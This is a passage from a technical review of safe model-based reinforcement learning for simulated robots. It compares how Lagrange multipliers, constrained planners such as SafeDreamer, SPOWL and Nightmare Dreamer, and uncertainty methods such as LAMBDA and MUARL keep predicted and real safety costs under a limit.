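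The limit still holds if the multiplier that the task requires is below the cap. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the required multiplier by ten, so a cap that works in one task can be far too low in another. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend retuning the starting multiplier and the three gains for new tasks. OSRP-Lag is partly protected against a low cap because its planner first discards plans whose predicted cost is over the limit and uses the multiplier only to rank the rest.

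Designers often cap a multiplier to keep a large value from destabilising the actor. Stooke and colleagues instead divide the whole objective by $1+\lambda$, which keeps the update from growing too large. At $\lambda=9$, reward has a weight of 10% and cost 90%. They can also rescale the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 means equal weight in any task. In PointGoal1, this made the learning curves nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

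### Why a limit of 2 can give a cost near zero

SafeDreamer sets the limit to 2 rather than zero in image-based tasks to allow for the small cost that its models predict even in safe states. If the model adds 0.0015 to every step of a 1,000-step episode, a perfectly safe plan has a predicted cost of 1.5, which leaves only 0.5 for actual hazards. The real cost can then be close to zero even though the limit isn't. This works only while the model overestimates cost. If it underestimates cost, as CA-MAMBA's model did, the same limit allows a real cost above 2.

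A limit near zero also makes an agent's multiplier slow to fall. Cost can exceed the limit by any amount but can't go below zero, so with a limit of 2 the excess is never less than −2. With a penalty of 1, a single cost estimate of 42 raises BSRP-Lag's multiplier by 40, and undoing this takes 20 updates at zero cost. With a limit of zero, the multiplier can't fall at all unless the model predicts negative costs. Each small overestimate of cost raises it, so reward counts for less and less. This may be why BSRP-Lag needed more data to converge in the tasks where it worked with a limit of zero.

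Huang and colleagues tested several limits for BSRP-Lag, running it for 8 million steps in PointGoal1 and 4 million in PointGoal2. Lower limits brought the cost closer to zero in both tasks, but tended to reduce the reward in PointGoal1. The limit therefore controls the cost even though BSRP-Lag compares it with a sum of imagined returns, which is on a different scale from the cost of an episode. Because lower limits can also reduce the reward, a fair comparison between agents has to give them the same effective limit.

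### When an agent misses its limit

An agent that exceeds its cost limit may have a poor cost model or a poorly set multiplier. Shmueli and Shperberg tried to distinguish these causes by training CA-MAMBA with different multiplier rules and leaving everything else unchanged. CA-MAMBA rescales its reward and cost advantages to the same spread before combining them, so a multiplier of 1 gives them equal weight.

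Shmueli and Shperberg used one task from each of two benchmarks. In 8m, a StarCraft battle, eight allied soldiers fight eight enemies. Each allied soldier lost adds 1 to the cost, as does each survivor if any enemies remain at the end, and the cost limit is zero. In HalfCheetah, two agents each control three joints of a running robot, which incurs cost while it exceeds a speed threshold, and the limit is 5. The table gives averages over three runs per rule, after 100,000 steps in 8m and 1 million in HalfCheetah. For HalfCheetah, they trained two sets of three runs with the multiplier fixed at 1.

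| Multiplier | 8m: cost | 8m: battles won | 8m: final multiplier | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost | HalfCheetah: runs within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% | 0 | 2683 | 473.7 | 0 of 3 |
| Learned from imagined cost | 2.49 | 95% | 0.22 | 1971 | 29.1 | 2 of 3 |
| Learned from real cost | 2.05 | 95% | 0.54 | 1974 | 18.2 | 1 of 3 |
| Learned from real cost, starting at 1 | – | – | – | 2266 | 4.0 | 2 of 3 |
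| PID on real cost | 8.00 | 0% | 8.28 | 2077 | 6.1 | 1 of 3 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% | 1 | 1954 and 1985 | 0.6 and 2.4 | 6 of 6 |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% | 5 | – | – | – |

In HalfCheetah, equal weight kept cost within the limit in all six runs and earned about the same reward as the learned multiplier, with which cost exceeded the limit by a factor of 3.6. Shmueli and Shperberg infer that the model's cost estimates were good enough and that the learned multiplier was too slow.

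CA-MAMBA applies a step size of $10^{-5}$ four times per episode, so losing all eight soldiers in a battle raises the multiplier by only 0.00032. Raising it from 0 to 1 would take 3,125 such defeats, roughly the number of battles in the whole run. Starting the multiplier at 1 reduced the average HalfCheetah cost to 4.0 with no loss of reward, which fits SafeDojo's finding that the starting value matters most. A step size ten times larger also met the limit of 5, but with 25% less reward.

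The first half of the inference is harder to defend beyond this one task. In 8m, no rule met the limit, and the difference between equal weight and the learned multiplier was smaller than the variation between runs. Something other than the multiplier must have kept the cost above zero, perhaps the cost model or the difficulty of winning without casualties. On two tasks with a four-legged robot and limits of 0.2 and 1, none of the learned or PID rules succeeded, and Shmueli and Shperberg didn't test equal weight there. The HalfCheetah comparison also uses older runs for the learned multiplier than for the other rules.

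Equal weight is also an easy test of the cost model. Because CA-MAMBA rescales the advantages, underestimating every cost by a third does no harm, although errors that vary between states can still worsen the actor's training. A multiplier updated from imagined cost also needs the predicted costs to be the right size. In both tasks, updating the multiplier from imagined cost led to a higher average final cost than updating it from real cost. With a looser HalfCheetah limit of 25, the gap was larger, at 87.0 compared with 16.6, but the runs varied too much for three per setting to be conclusive.

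A fixed weight can't replace a learned multiplier either, because it doesn't adjust to the limit. With the limit at 25, the HalfCheetah agents using equal weight had costs of only 2.7 and 1.2 and earned 10% and 25% less reward than the agents with a learned multiplier. In 8m, a weight of 5 performed very badly.

A slow multiplier may also explain why Safe SLAC didn't reach very low cost when Huang and colleagues reran it. They lowered its cost limit from 25 to 2 without retuning the multiplier.

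### Signs of a badly set multiplier

When training oscillates, the cost and the multiplier rise and fall with the same period, and the multiplier trails by about a quarter of a cycle. The average cost can look acceptable while the agent breaks the limit half the time, so the curve for a single run is more informative than an average over several runs. The usual remedy is to add a proportional term to the multiplier update. Raising the integral gain may only make the oscillation faster.

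**A policy that stands still** has near-zero reward and, in Safety Gym, near-zero cost. This behavior appears when the multiplier becomes large before the agent has learned the task. In Safety Gym the multiplier then falls, because a stationary robot is safe, and the agent may recover. In 8m it can't, because a battle that runs out of time counts every survivor as a loss. The PID rule pushed the multiplier past 8 within 600 steps, and the soldiers learned to avoid combat. The cost stayed at its maximum of 8, which kept the multiplier high. Training the same agent with the multiplier at zero shows whether it can learn the task at all.

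In one of three HalfCheetah runs with a cost limit of 5, CA-MAMBA's PID multiplier hit its cap of 100. If raising the cap lowers the cost, the cap was too low for the scale of the reward. If the multiplier climbs to the new cap and the cost doesn't change, the cost model probably fails to predict the cost of unsafe actions. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example with two actions. The safe action has no reward and no cost, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, but the model predicts zero cost for both. The agent always picks the unsafe action, however high the real cost drives the multiplier.

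## Planning each action under a cost limit

A Lagrange multiplier changes a robot's behaviour slowly because the actor needs many updates to respond to a new weight on cost. An online planner can apply the cost limit to every decision. Before each real action, OSRP, the basic online-planning variant of SafeDreamer, simulates hundreds of action sequences and discards those whose predicted cost is too high. Once the cost head can detect a hazard, the planner can avoid it at the next step without further actor training.

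### The constrained cross-entropy method

*Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) introduced the search that OSRP uses. This search extends the cross-entropy method, which draws random candidates from a distribution, scores them, refits the distribution to the best few (the elites) and repeats. Over several rounds, the candidates gather around good solutions.

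Choosing elites is harder under a constraint because every candidate may violate it at the start. Some earlier planners discarded all violating candidates, which could leave no elites for refitting. Wen and Topcu instead pick the lowest-cost candidates while too few meet the limit, and the highest-reward compliant candidates once enough do. This lets the search progress towards safe candidates even if it starts with none.

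In the original method, each candidate is a whole policy, scored by running it in a simulator. Huang and colleagues apply the same rules to short action sequences and score them in the world model. The original paper's convergence results concern a long search over policies, so they don't guarantee that a few rounds of search in a learned model will converge.

### One decision, step by step

OSRP chooses a single real action as follows.

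1. The encoder infers the current latent state from the new image.
2. The planner sets up a normal distribution for each of the next 15 actions. Its initial variance is 1, which is wide for actions that range from −1 to 1.
3. It draws 500 action sequences, and the world model rolls each of them forward.
4. For each sequence, it computes a reward return, which includes the reward critic's estimate of what follows. It also adds up the predicted cost over the 15 steps and scales the total to a whole episode.
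5. It marks a sequence as safe if the scaled cost is below the limit, and then selects the elites.
6. It replaces the mean and standard deviation of each action with those of the elites.
7. After six rounds of steps 3 to 6, it draws a sequence from the final distribution. The robot executes the first action, and the planner starts again from the next image.

The selection in step 5 depends on how many sequences are safe. If fewer than a set number $N_s$ are safe, the planner ranks all sequences by scaled cost alone, lowest first. Otherwise, it drops the unsafe sequences and ranks the rest by reward return, $J^R$.

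OSRP-Lag changes only the ranking of safe sequences. It scores them by

$$J^R-\lambda J^C,$$

where $\lambda$ is the PID multiplier and $J^C$ is the long-term cost return, which includes the cost critic's estimate of everything after the 15th step.

The following example has four sequences, a limit of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1. For simplicity, the planner keeps only the top sequence.

| Sequence | Reward return | Cost over 15 steps | Scaled cost | Long-term cost return | OSRP-Lag score |
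|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through a hazard | 6.0 | 2.00 | 133 | 5.0 | – |
| Close past it, towards a second hazard | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 4.70 |
| Wide detour | 4.8 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Standing still | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.49 |

Three sequences pass the safety test. If $N_s$ is 3 or less, OSRP picks the close pass because it earns the most reward, while OSRP-Lag picks the detour because the critic predicts a cost at the second hazard. If $N_s$ is 4, there are too few safe sequences, and both planners pick standing still.

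Huang and colleagues left the cost critic out of the safety test so that the critic's errors could not affect the test. With a multiplier of zero, OSRP-Lag is the same as OSRP, and a higher multiplier can only change the order of sequences that have already passed. A sequence that fails the test is therefore rejected even if the critic underestimates its cost.

The planner can choose a dangerous action even when its predictions are right. If half of the elites pass a hazard on the left and half on the right, their average leads straight into it. Later rounds usually correct this, because sequences close to that average fail the test and the remaining elites mostly pass on the same side. But the robot executes an action drawn from the final distribution, and the algorithm does not test the sequence it draws. Testing it would take only 15 more latent steps. The fallback ranking also always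 returns a sequence, so a robot with no safe option carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost that the planner has found.

### How strict the safety test is

As a formula, the safety test is

$$\frac{J^{C,H}}{H}\,L<b,$$

where $J^{C,H}$ is the predicted cost over the horizon $H=15$, $L$ is the episode length and $b=2$ is the limit. The sum discounts later costs, but over 15 steps at a factor of 0.997 this changes them by at most 4%.

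With $L=1{,}000$, a single step with a predicted 100% chance of being unsafe gives a scaled cost of $1000/15\approx67$, far above the limit of 2. A sequence passes only if its total predicted cost is below $2\times15/1000=0.03$, an average of 0.002 per step. The planner therefore rejects a sequence if the model predicts a 3% chance of one unsafe step.

SafeDreamer repeats each action, so it makes only 250 decisions in a 1,000-step episode. Huang and colleagues call $L$ the episode length without specifying whether it counts steps or decisions. Their evaluation uses episodes of length 1,000, but their training algorithm selects one action in each of $L$ loop iterations, which would make $L$ equal to 250. In that case, one certain unsafe step scales to 17, and the total predicted cost must stay below 0.12. The planner rejects a clearly predicted hazard under either reading, but the amount of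 background error it can tolerate in the cost head differs by a factor of four. Anyone who reimplements the planner needs to determine what $L$ counts before tuning the limit.

The test is also much stricter than the constraint it stands for, which tolerates some unsafe steps. With $L=1{,}000$, raising the limit to 25 would make the planner more tolerant of uncertain predictions, but it would still reject every sequence with one certain unsafe step, because the converted cost of that step is 67. The planner also doesn't track the cost that the robot has already incurred, so it can't save its budget for a shortcut that is worth the harm. Part of OSRP's low cost therefore comes from this conversion and not from the accuracy of its model.

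### The price of each decision

At 45,000 latent steps per decision, OSRP generates 11.25 million imagined steps in an episode, close to the 12 million that LAMBDA uses for training. Unlike LAMBDA, OSRP must keep generating them after training, for as long as the robot operates. A graphics processor can roll the 500 sequences forward in parallel, but each round depends on the previous round, and each latent state depends on the one before it. At least 90 model steps must therefore run in order before each action. Huang and colleagues say they also developed BSRP-Lag because of the time planning takes.

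### Why a short plan needs a critic

A plan covers 15 decisions, or 60 simulator steps, so the safety test misses any danger beyond that. Suppose the goal lies past a passage that ends in a hazard 20 decisions away. A 15-decision plan into the passage has no predicted cost, so OSRP takes it. After about five more decisions, the hazard comes within the horizon. If the robot can still stop or turn around, the short horizon has only delayed it. If it is moving too fast, or an obstacle blocks the way back, every action sequence still available is unsafe. A cost critic can assign the passage a high cost before the robot enters it, which is why Huang and colleagues added the multiplier and the critic to the planner.

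To test planning without critics, As and colleagues kept LAMBDA's world model but replaced its actor and critics with the planner from *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). This planner searches for high-reward action sequences and rejects unsafe ones. The original LAMBDA did considerably better than this version. When the goal was out of view, LAMBDA typically turned on the spot until the goal appeared, while the planner seemed unable to find it. Turning brings no reward in the next few steps, so an agent has reason to do it only if it estimates later reward.

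This is good evidence that a planner needs to account for what happens beyond its planning horizon, but mostly for reward. The experiment also removed the actor and both critics together, so it can't show how much the cost critic contributes or how a planner that kept the critics would have done.

Huang and colleagues tested a baseline, MPC:sim, that runs the constrained cross-entropy search in the real simulator, so its predictions have no model error. It uses a horizon of 15 and no critics. MPC:sim still struggled to stay safe among the moving gremlins of PointButton1, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the combination of a short horizon and no cost critic.

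That explanation fits OSRP poorly, because OSRP has the same horizon and its decisions don't use a cost critic either. Yet Huang and colleagues report that all SafeDreamer variants converged to nearly zero cost in the image-based tasks with a limit of 2. MPC:sim differs from OSRP in two other ways that could matter. First, it draws only 150 sequences per round, because running the simulator takes a lot of computation, and so may miss a safe route that 500 would find. Second, its costs are exactly 0 or 1. A learned cost head can assign some risk to positions just outside a hazard, and a threshold of 0.03 or 0.12 then keeps the robot at a distance. With exact costs, a plan that passes very close to a gremlin is rated as safe as one that stays far away, even though a slightly different action could incur a cost. Running MPC:sim with 500 sequences, and then with a cost critic, would separate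 these explanations.

### SafeDreamer's variants, task by task

No variant of SafeDreamer was best everywhere. In PointButton1, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag. Huang and colleagues suggest that planning at every step lets the agent respond to the gremlins' current movements. BSRP-Lag's actor also receives an up-to-date latent state, but it must have learned the right response beforehand, whereas OSRP can work one out for the current situation.

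BSRP-Lag did better than OSRP and OSRP-Lag on PointPush1. The robot can push the box fastest by wedging its head into the gap in the middle of the box. BSRP-Lag learned to do this, while OSRP and OSRP-Lag had difficulty finding the technique. Huang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limited number and length of the planned sequences. A random search has to find a precise series of movements within six rounds and then find it again at later decisions, while an actor can improve the same movement a little with each training update.

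SafeDreamer's settings may be another cause. The planner can add action sequences from an actor that maximises only reward, which gives the search a good starting point. It adds an extra 5%, or 25 sequences per round, when the inputs are sensor vectors, but none when they are images. In the image-based PointPush1, the planner therefore couldn't have used the actor's skill even if the actor had learned to wedge the robot's head into the box. Adding the actor's sequences there would be an easy way to test this explanation.

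In the more crowded PointGoal2, OSRP-Lag tended to be more cautious than OSRP. The two differ only in the weighted long-term cost, so comparing them shows the effect of the critic and the multiplier more directly than the experiments with critic-free planners do. Where obstacles are dense, most routes eventually lead near another hazard, and the critic's predicted cost lowers their scores. More caution isn't necessarily better, since OSRP already rejects sequences with visible danger in the next 15 steps.

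Each of these differences was seen in one task, and Huang and colleagues offer their explanations as possibilities. Planning may suit tasks in which the danger changes from moment to moment, while a trained actor may suit tasks that need a practised movement. An agent that has both could choose between them at each step.

### SPOWL: a plan has to beat the policy

SPOWL, by Latyshev and colleagues, makes that choice. Its planner looks only three steps ahead, so it depends heavily on its critics. Latyshev and colleagues first tried ordinary constrained cross-entropy planning with a fixed threshold and two ways of estimating a sequence's cost.

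The local estimate adds up the predicted costs of the three steps. The agent quickly learned to earn reward, partly because these predictions were too low early in training. But to stay safe, it needed a threshold so small that it earned less reward. With a threshold of 1, each three-step plan may contain roughly one violation, so a 200-step episode could accumulate about 70.

The global estimate adds the cost critic's value for everything after the third step. This value starts high because the critic predicts the cost of following a policy that is still unsafe. Almost every sequence then exceeds a low threshold, and the robot barely explores. Reward started to rise only after the estimate had fallen below the threshold. Latyshev and colleagues tested thresholds from 1 to 25 and found that high ones led to a steep rise in violations. A critic therefore solves the short-horizon problem but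 makes a fixed threshold hard to choose, because its estimates change as the policy improves.

SPOWL's solution is to compare each sequence with what its own safe policy, the augmented-Lagrangian actor, would do. At each decision, the planner generates a set $A_\pi$ of sequences from this policy and another set from a normal distribution. It gives every sequence a predicted reward $J^M$ and a predicted cost $J^M_c$, which both include the critics' long-term estimates. The thresholds are the averages over the policy's sequences:

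$$d^R=\frac{1}{|A_\pi|}\sum_{a\in A_\pi}J^M(a),\qquad d^c=\frac{1}{|A_\pi|}\sum_{a\in A_\pi}J^M_c(a).$$

A sequence qualifies if its reward is at least $d^R$ and its cost is at most $d^c$. If too many qualify, the planner keeps those with the highest reward, and if none do, it uses the policy's sequences. It then refits the normal distribution and repeats the search.

Suppose the policy's sequences have an average reward of 5 and an average cost of 10. A candidate with a reward of 5.5 and a cost of 9 qualifies, but one with a reward of 8 and a cost of 11 doesn't, because its cost is above the average. Later in training, the policy's average cost may be 0.5, and the first candidate's cost of 9 would then be far too high.

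After the search, SPOWL checks the planned action $a_{\text{plan}}$ once more. The robot executes it only if the reward critic rates it at least as high as the policy's action and the cost critic rates it no more costly:

$$\hat Q(z_t,a_{\text{plan}})\ge\hat Q(z_t,\pi(z_t))\quad\text{and}\quad \hat Q_c(z_t,a_{\text{plan}})\le\hat Q_c(z_t,\pi(z_t)).$$

Otherwise it executes the policy's action. This check doesn't roll the model forward, so it can catch a plan that looks good only because the model predicted the next three steps badly. But the search and the check use the same critics. If the cost critic fails to detect a type of hazard, a plan that leads into it can pass both.

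The thresholds also contain no cost limit. They require a plan to be no worse than the policy by the critics' estimates, which is a weak requirement while the policy is unsafe. Latyshev and colleagues apply the limit only when training the actor, where they hold the cost critic's estimate to 0.1. Because the thresholds depend on the policy, the planner doesn't block exploration at the start of training, but it also tolerates roughly as much predicted cost as the untrained policy incurs.

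Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with versions that used only plans or only the policy. The plan-only version did well in PointGoal1, where the robot's movements are easy to predict, although slow learning of cost made it less safe during training. Planning also helped avoid danger in PointPush1, where a badly placed box can cause trouble later. The policy-only version learned faster in DoggoGoal1, where the robot must coordinate its legs. The full agent took over 60% of its actions from plans and earned more reward than either version in most tasks. Its advantage was especially clear in PointPush1, where SafeDreamer's planners had difficulty. SPOWL's search includes action sequences from a trained policy, so this result fits the idea that SafeDreamer's image-based planner did poorly because it lacked them.

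### SPOWL's results

The table shows SPOWL and SafeDreamer after 5 million steps, both with sensor vectors as observations. The cost rate covers the whole of training.

| Task | SPOWL: reward | SPOWL: cost | SPOWL: cost rate | SafeDreamer: reward | SafeDreamer: cost | SafeDreamer: cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 0.0133 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 0.0160 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 0.0280 | 5.2 | 0 | 0.0221 |
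| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 0.0103 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 0.0071 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.0269 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0159 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 0.0113 | 6.6 | 0 | 0.0127 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 0.0286 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.0260 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 0.0275 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0218 |

SPOWL earned more reward in every task, and its final cost was 5.4 or less. The reward it gave up for this safety, compared with TD-MPC2, the unconstrained agent it builds on, varied by task. In PointGoal1, TD-MPC2 earned 27.5, barely more than SPOWL, with a cost of 52.3. In PointButton1, TD-MPC2 earned 33.4, more than three times SPOWL's reward, with a cost of 103.3.

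The cost rates are less favourable to SPOWL, whose rate was lower than SafeDreamer's in only two of the seven tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. SafeDreamer earned almost no reward in PointButton1, DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, and a robot that makes little progress towards its goal may also meet fewer hazards. That explanation doesn't apply to PointPush1, where SafeDreamer made real progress and still had a cost rate 31% lower than SPOWL's.

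SPOWL's final costs also leave out most of the harm it did while learning. In PointGoal1, its trained policy averaged 1.5 unsafe steps per episode, but it averaged 13.3 per 1,000 steps over all of training. Its total cost over 5 million training steps ranged from about 52,000 in PointPush1 to 143,000 in DoggoGoal1. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training and aim to reduce them next.

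The comparison is not entirely fair to SafeDreamer. In AntGoal1, it couldn't start collecting data because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps and the task can end sooner. This failure comes from the software setup, so it isn't evidence about its planner. The results table also doesn't show which SafeDreamer variant produced the scores, although the variants behaved quite differently in Huang and colleagues' own tests.

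### Nightmare Dreamer: switching between two actors

Oseni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nightmare Dreamer*, avoid the search altogether. Their agent has a control actor, which maximises reward, and a safe actor, which keeps cost down. Both learn from imagined rollouts in a recurrent state-space model. At each real step, the agent imagines what would happen if the control actor stayed in charge for the next $H$ steps and adds up the predicted cost, including that of the current state:

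$$C_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=0}^{H}\hat c_{t+i}.$$

If $C_{\text{sum}}$ exceeds a safety budget $b_s$, the safe actor chooses the action; otherwise, the control actor does. With a horizon of 15, this takes 15 latent steps per decision, compared with OSRP's 45,000.

The budget in this rule can't be the usual limit for an episode. If each step costs at most 1, the sum over 16 states is at most 16, so with a budget of 25 the safe actor would never take over. The rule has no cost critic, so a danger beyond the horizon does not trigger a switch. Once the safe actor has moved the robot away from the danger, the predicted cost drops and the control actor takes over again. The robot may then alternate between approaching a boundary and retreating from it.

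The safe actor minimises the cost return, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and imitates the control actor. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the two actors' actions, and the safe actor's loss favours actions that look like the control actor's. This lets the safe actor make progress on the task without receiving the reward directly.

The multiplier depends on the average real cost of the last 50 steps, whichever actor chose the actions. If the control actor keeps hitting an obstacle because the model fails to predict the collision, the multiplier should rise and make the safe actor more cautious. But the control actor has no cost term in its loss, so it behaves as before, and a higher multiplier doesn't fix the failure to switch to the safe actor. The printed update also subtracts the excess cost from the multiplier, so a violation would reduce the weight on cost. This is probably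 a misprint, since the method needs the opposite sign to work as Oseni and colleagues describe it.

Oseni and colleagues claim "nearly zero safety violations" in their abstract and zero violations in their conclusion. Their results support only the weaker claim, since the agent's cost stayed below the budget and came close to zero. They tested only one task, Circle1, with the Point and Car robots. In this task, which has no moving obstacles, the robot earns reward for circling and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a fixed boundary.

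The evidence on efficiency is also weak. Nightmare Dreamer trained for 1 million steps and the model-free baselines for 10 million. The paper claims a nearly twentyfold improvement, which would require the agent to match the baselines' final performance after about 500,000 steps. Oseni and colleagues show this only through learning curves, and they report no cost rate or total training cost. They also leave comparisons with other world-model agents to future work, so it is unknown whether one imagined rollout per decision can match the safety of OSRP's search.

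## Guarding against errors in predicted cost

OSRP rejects a plan only if its world model predicts danger, and Nightmare Dreamer switches to its safe actor only if its model does the same. If the model wrongly predicts that a hazard is safe, either agent can drive into it. Latyshev and colleagues made SPOWL switch back to its trained policy to limit model error, but this helps only if the critics detect the hazard.

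### How the agent finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a robot has two routes to its goal and a cost limit of 25 per episode. The model predicts the reward for each route correctly but misses a hazard on the shorter one.

| Route | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Shortcut | 14 | 60 | 5 |

If the agent predicted cost correctly, it would take the detour once its multiplier exceeded 0.073, because the shortcut gains only 4 units of reward for 55 extra unsafe steps. But it wrongly predicts that the routes are equally safe, so it prefers the shortcut at every value of the multiplier. If it updates the multiplier from imagined cost, it computes a cost of 5, well below the limit, and lowers the multiplier to zero.

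A cost model that is accurate on average can still lead an agent into a hazard. If there are 100 hazardous shortcuts, all more rewarding than the detour, the model might correctly predict that 99 of them exceed the cost limit. A robot that picked a shortcut at random would rarely choose the misjudged one, but an agent that searches for the most rewarding route with a predicted cost under the limit will choose it every time. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "model exploitation" for policies that find high rewards that exist only because the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe how this could happen to a robot whose latent state no longer represents a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in carrying out the action may leave the robot too little time to stop.

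If the model instead overestimates cost, predicting 60 for a route that is actually safe, the agent avoids the route and never collects the data that would correct the prediction. Underestimates get corrected because the agent takes the route and records what happens, but only after real constraint violations. In the example, the robot spends 60 steps in the hazard before the cost head receives any evidence of the mistake.

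### Learning about danger without causing it

During training, the agent needs an accurate cost model to avoid violations, but without prior knowledge or earlier data, it can learn what is unsafe only by committing violations.

In the LAMBDA paper, As and colleagues leave open how to satisfy constraints during learning and not just at the end. They suggest giving the agent prior knowledge, such as the mapping from a state to its cost. LAMBDA might then learn a safe policy from imagined experience alone, without violating any constraint in the real world.

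Such a mapping would solve only part of the problem. Even if it correctly assigns a cost of 1 to touching a gremlin, the agent can still mispredict where the gremlin will be in ten steps. The mapping also has to work on the model's latent states, which have no explicit entry for the robot's position. The alternatives are to collect examples of danger elsewhere, or to start with a policy known to be safe and move away from it cautiously. All of these approaches still need some protection against the remaining errors.

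### LAMBDA's five sampled models

LAMBDA's protection relies on the idea that many different models can fit the same data. Their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful but may differ where data are sparse, and the agent can treat these differences as a warning.

A Bayesian treatment would assign a probability to every possible setting of the model's weights. Calculating these probabilities exactly is infeasible, so LAMBDA, by As and colleagues, approximates them with SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which fits a normal distribution to the weights that the network passes through during training. After 500 updates, LAMBDA records the weights every 200 updates and keeps the last 20 sets. It varies the learning rate in cycles so that the weights cover a wider region. Standard SWAG uses the end of a training run on fixed data, but LAMBDA's data keep changing, so its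 running average counts older records less. SWAG needs less memory and computation than training several world models separately.

At each policy update, LAMBDA draws five sets of weights from this distribution. From the same starting state, it rolls out all five models with the current policy and takes the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate. If $\mathcal P$ is the set of plausible models, the problem it tries to solve is

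$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p'\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,p')\le d.$$

LAMBDA uses the highest reward and the highest cost predicted by its five models, even when these come from different models. For the shortcut, the models might predict rewards of 13, 14, 15, 12 and 16 and costs of 5, 8, 4, 41 and 12. LAMBDA would use the fifth model's reward of 16 and the fourth model's cost of 41, which is over the limit of 25. An agent that averaged the models would accept the shortcut, because the average cost is only 14. High reward estimates encourage the agent to try promising behaviour, while high cost estimates discourage it from relying on one favourable prediction.

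LAMBDA did better with this rule than with averaging, but As and colleagues show that result only as learning curves. Averaging also removed the optimism about reward, so a version that used average predicted rewards and the highest predicted costs would be a better test of pessimism about cost.

### When the largest of five is too small

The largest estimate is an upper bound on the real cost only if at least one sampled model predicts a cost that high. As and colleagues assume that the true model is in the set of plausible models. Even then, all five sampled models may underestimate the cost. If one in five plausible models predicts a particular hazard, the chance that all five samples miss it is $0.8^5$, or 33%. LAMBDA partly compensates by drawing new models for every update, so the hazard would still influence about two thirds of its updates.

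The bound isn't reliable even under ideal conditions. If the true environment is one more draw from the distribution that produced the five models, each of the six is equally likely to have the highest cost for a given policy. The real cost therefore exceeds the largest of the five estimates one time in six.

Mistakes that all five models share are worse, because more samples don't help. The models come from the same training run and the same recordings. If the robot has never touched a gremlin, all five may predict zero cost for touching one, so their disagreement would be small where the agent most needs a warning.

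The rule can also overestimate cost when the models agree. Each model contributes one random rollout, so the five estimates vary by chance. If they are normally distributed around the correct value, the largest is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high. This may contribute to the excessive pessimism that Hogewind and colleagues criticise in LAMBDA.

### Disagreement can fade while errors grow

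Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement between models reveals errors in the rollouts of a recurrent state-space model, the kind of model that LAMBDA and SafeDreamer use. They trained Dreamer agents on four simulated movement tasks, with five runs per task. To measure uncertainty, they trained five small networks to predict the next latent state and calculated how much the predictions disagreed. They then generated 50-step imagined rollouts, executed the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones.

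Disagreement between the networks was high at unfamiliar starting states, as it should be. But it soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an "attractor" effect in which imagined states drift towards regions that the training data cover well, where the networks agree even though the real robot is somewhere else. The model also consistently overestimated reward, probably because the familiar regions were those of successful behaviour.

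If a cost model behaves the same way, imagined rollouts will drift towards states that are familiar and therefore mostly safe. Predicted cost would then be too low, which would fit CA-MAMBA's underestimates in 17 of 18 training runs. This is a conjecture, because Berger and colleagues measured reward, not cost. Their rollouts were also more than three times as long as LAMBDA's, and they used a separate set of one-step predictors instead of complete sampled models. However, they found the same pattern with both continuous latent variables, as in LAMBDA, and discrete ones, as in SafeDreamer.

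Predictions stayed accurate when the model received a new image before each step and predicted only one step ahead. Shorter rollouts from recently observed states should therefore reduce the problem, though the agent then relies more on its critics. Berger and colleagues doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone can solve it and suggest changing the latent model itself.

### MUARL: a limit on uncertainty

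LAMBDA uses uncertainty to raise its estimate of cost, while MUARL (model-based uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning) penalises uncertainty directly. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, listed at ICLR 2026, presents MUARL as an extension of TD-MPC2, the planning agent that SPOWL also builds on.

MUARL estimates uncertainty with evidential deep learning, which needs only one pass through one network. In the standard version for continuous quantities, the network outputs a prediction and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They separate two kinds of uncertainty:

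$$\text{randomness in the environment}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{lack of knowledge}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

Here $\nu$ acts like the number of observations behind the prediction. If the first quantity is 0.04, the second is 0.002 at $\nu=20$ and 0.08 at $\nu=0.5$. The network learns $\nu$ rather than counting observations, so it can still be too confident in a region the agent has never visited.

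The planner samples action sequences and favours those with high scores. It has one adaptive multiplier for predicted cost and another for uncertainty. A simple score of this kind is

$$J^R-\lambda_c\,(J^C-d_c)-\lambda_u\,(U-d_u),$$

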